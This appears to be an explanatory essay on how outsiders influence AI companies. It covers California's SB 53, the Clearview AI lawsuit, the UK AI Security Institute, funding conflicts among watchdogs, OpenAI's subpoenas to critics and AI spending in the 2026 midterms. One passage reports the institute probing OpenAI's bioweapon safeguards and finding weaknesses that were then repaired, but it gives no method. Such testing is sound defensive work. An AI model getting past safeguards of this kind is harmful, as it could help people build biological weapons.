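California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which several companies already did voluntarily, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The main change is that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

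People without computing degrees did much of the campaigning. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, is a lawyer, as is Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), by Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, describes a campaign lasting several years. The signatories of a letter published by Encode AI (2025) included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Their argument required no knowledge of how models work. They compared AI with social media, which legislators had left unregulated for more than a decade while children used it.

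The sponsors also had help from people with other motives. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a policy, and the July 2025 amendments drew on their report, according to Encode AI. Anthropic supported the final bill, and Meta called it a positive step. KQED's headline was less flattering: *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

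The amendments support KQED's view, because several weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, stopped cities and counties from passing their own frontier AI rules, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*), or about $1 million every 16 minutes. But the penalty applies to each violation, and a public finding that a company broke its safety plan might hurt it more than the fine.

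The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The campaigners probably deserve much of the credit for California having the law, since they tried again after a veto. The governor and the companies had more influence over how strict it was. The title of the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents it as good for business. The law suits critics who want companies to be more open about their safety practices, but it does little for those who want companies to stop building more powerful models, because a company can comply and keep building them.

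### The lawsuit against Clearview AI

In January 2020 The New York Times revealed that a small company, Clearview AI, had copied billions of photographs from websites and was selling police a tool that could identify strangers. The ACLU sued the company that May in Illinois, where a 2008 law forbids companies from collecting face measurements without consent. The other plaintiffs included groups that work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers, all of whom can be in danger if a stranger is able to identify them.

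In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling it to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

Almost everyone who mattered in this case could have done their part without a computing degree: a reporter, the lawyers, the staff of the support groups, and the people who had persuaded Illinois to pass the law 12 years earlier. The lawsuit was only partly responsible for Clearview dropping its private customers. A few weeks before the ACLU sued, the company had said it would do this because it already faced another case under the same law. The settlement made that promise binding. Police forces outside Illinois could remain customers, so people who object to facial recognition in general gained much less than people who object to private companies using it.

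Lawyers in a state without such a law would have struggled to bring the same case, though they can sometimes adapt an older kind of claim. Hashim and Irwin report that the eight state attorneys general suing OpenAI over harm to minors copied their consumer-protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. Most of its testers are technical, but it also employs political scientists, psychologists, biologists, policy advisers and operations staff. Many jobs are fixed-term, and staff need security clearance, which normally requires having lived in Britain for several years.

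In 2025 the institute tried to get past the safeguards OpenAI had built to stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons. That September, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and that some had led it to repair its systems or retrain the filters that check conversations.

This is good evidence that government testing can improve a product, but it comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing cooperative. The company also has its own testers, who might have found the same weaknesses a little later. The best reason to think the institute added something is that it can consult government weapons experts, whom a company can't easily hire. A stronger test would give the institute and the company's staff equal time with the same model and count the serious weaknesses that only the institute found.

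Social scientists at the institute have had a less direct influence. There is no well-known case of a company changing a model because of their experiment on political persuasion.

### What outsiders can see

Buolamwini and Gebru needed no special permission for their audit, because the three companies sold access to their programs. Other questions require much more cooperation:

| What the outsider gets | What it can reveal | Who controls it |
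|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Errors and harmful answers | The company, through its terms of use |
| An unreleased model, perhaps with safeguards switched off | Dangerous abilities before the public has access | The company, through a voluntary agreement |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its own rules | The company, unless a regulator can demand them |

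Companies can withdraw the first two kinds of access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy, but a US consumer protection official said the company's privacy settlement with the government did not require it to disable the accounts. Britain set up its institute without legal power to demand models, so the institute has relied on companies agreeing to share them.

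A company can also restrict access without withdrawing it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, down from months previously. That August, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't know whether an earlier draft was blunter.

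*Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports that in auditing outside AI, companies have compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them, and have used non-disclosure agreements to hide findings. Making audits compulsory would not solve this if companies could still choose their auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects accounting firms, standards bodies and venture capital to shape much of the new algorithmic auditing industry. A lawyer or social scientist who joins an auditing firm may therefore depend on AI companies for income without working at one.

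Access has improved in some ways. In November 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) described a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up its internal work. Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was hardly reassuring. Regulators can insist on more access. The EU AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a provider that refuses. Under California's law, the state receives summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally, but the California State Assembly notes that these are confidential, so journalists and campaigners can't check them.

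### Who pays

Outsiders can rarely calculate what share of a nonprofit's money comes from each donor. American charities publish their total income, but most can remove donors' names from the public version of their tax return. The main sources are easier to identify:

| Body | Known funding | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Mostly foundations | Its founders worked at Google and Microsoft when it began |
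| DAIR | $3.7 million from foundations at its launch, including Ford and MacArthur | Its founder used to work at Google |
| METR | Donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project in 2024 | Companies provide access to models and free computing |
| GovAI | Donations, including about $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 | That funder's main donor invested in Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, so effectively 100% public money | Companies have decided whether to share unreleased models |

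An outside body's independence depends partly on what it would lose by publishing an unwelcome finding. DAIR could harshly criticize Google without losing access it needs, though a foundation that funds it might dislike its choice of subject. METR says it doesn't take payment from companies for evaluations, but it may still have a reason to be polite to them, because a company that felt badly treated could refuse to share its next model.

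Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, creates a different problem because it funds so many organisations. A think tank, a fellowship and a careers adviser may look independent of one another when all three depend on the same donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. If the couple lost interest in AI, many of these organisations would have to cut staff at the same time.

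Donations from people who work at AI companies could become much more important. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and many of its employees want to give some of their wealth to AI safety. Suppose an institute with a $5 million budget gets 40% of it from these employees. If they stopped giving, it would lose $2 million, enough to pay about 13 staff at $150,000 each. Even without pressure from Anthropic, the institute's director would think about that loss before publishing a report calling for the company to close. The donations could also pay for research that nobody else will fund, and some of the donors criticize their employer themselves.

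The OpenAI Foundation is even closer to its company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation shares all but one board member with OpenAI's business. Critics who accept its grants would therefore be taking money from nearly the same people they criticise. The Chronicle also reports that the foundation is not required to give away a minimum amount each year.

Universities have similar conflicts, as the Abdallas' study of researchers' CVs showed. Medicine has better evidence on whether company funding affects results. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results. The same comparison would be hard to make for AI ethics papers because they seldom reach a simple verdict on a product.

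Both the size and the terms of a grant can affect researchers' independence. In 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an institute on AI ethics. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Facebook would pay in yearly instalments and could stop without giving a reason. That power could make researchers cautious even if Facebook never interfered. Also in 2019, Amazon put $10 million into research on fairness in AI through the US National Science Foundation, which chose the projects. This gave Amazon less influence over individual researchers, although it still helped decide which subject received the money. Academics can also refuse company funding. FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the company dismissed Gebru and Mitchell.

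### Pressure on critics and government institutes

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with two subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence) from OpenAI, one for Encode and one for Calvin, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). OpenAI wanted documents showing whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had helped to found or fund Encode. Calvin said no such documents existed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI also asked for Calvin's messages about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

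OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics, and that sending a deputy was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments about making it consistent with other standards.

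Kwon's explanation is fairly reasonable for some of the requests to Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's argument. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a safety bill for a lawsuit about its corporate structure. It is also weaker for the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that said it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money and had publicly criticised his AI company.

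The subpoenas didn't stop Encode, and Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. But the Midas Project's founder said insurers then refused to cover the group because of news reports about its subpoena. A legal demand that costs a large company almost nothing can threaten a small nonprofit. People considering a job at such a group may want to ask whether it has a lawyer and insurance.

Government institutes face pressure from the politicians who control them. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, which gave it an interest in good relations with a company whose models its institute tested. The US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June. Neither change proves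 that testers softened a finding, but someone who wants to study discrimination now has less reason to apply to the British institute.

Many people at these institutes have worked for the companies they test, which raises the worry about capture, but former employees aren't always sympathetic to the companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute. Hashim and colleagues report that in October 2026 he said "We should stop AI progress now", starting with Anthropic or OpenAI acting alone.

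### Pay and job security

Lawyers and policy specialists usually earn considerably less at independent organizations than at technology companies. LawAI's research scholar post pays between 49% and 68% of the $205,000 median that the IAPP found in 2025 for legal and compliance staff working on AI governance in the technology sector. The two groups differ in experience, so the gap for the same person may be smaller. But these figures exclude bonuses and company shares, and at a frontier company the shares can be worth more than the salary.

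The pay gap with companies is smaller for people with political contacts, since Encode's federal affairs job pays about as much as many company jobs. The gap is largest in government, where a legal officer at the EU AI Office starts at about €53,400.

Outside jobs also tend to be shorter, because many have a fixed term or depend on the next donation. Company jobs usually have no end date, but companies have still closed some ethics and safety teams. People on those teams had often earned enough to live on while they looked for another job, but someone leaving a small nonprofit may not have.

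### The 2026 elections

AI groups had their first large test with American voters in the November 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs and sorts most of it into three camps:

| Groups | Main donors | Aim | Result in November |
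|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One light national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding safety rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they targeted lost |

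The pro-safety groups in the last two rows spent $44.4 million, well over half of the total. But Anthropic supplied part of that money, so it is hard to call this a victory of outsiders over the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups. A critic of the industry's power would agree with that grouping, even if Anthropic gave its money to support stricter rules.

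A super PAC's win rate is weak evidence that its spending changed results. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The perfect record of the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together needs similar caution. Gage counts 11 targets, but these were only ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat.

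A Democratic primary in New York that June is more informative because Democrats and Republicans weren't competing. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

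Voters opposed the industry most clearly on data centres, going against it in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. However, people can object to a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills without having an opinion on frontier AI.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI was playing a small but meaningful part, mostly by adding to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. Afterwards, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some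 local races and ballot measures.

The polls seem to conflict because pollsters asked different questions. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll, and 3% called AI the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in a Pew Research Center poll, according to 黄 (2026), in *国际观察丨美国中期选举*. Voters can consider AI a major factor without considering it the most important issue, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which are more unpopular.

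A small number of voters can still matter in a close race. If 0.5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics depends on combining small groups of voters who care intensely. That is plausible, but in a landslide election, few races are close enough for one such group to decide them.

The elections may have more effect by changing what legislators believe about voters. Hashim thinks members of Congress will fear Leading the Future less after its defeats, and expects that in early 2027 they will pass tough safety standards and compulsory testing of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless enough Republicans joined the Democrats to override his veto. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be among the new members voting on it.
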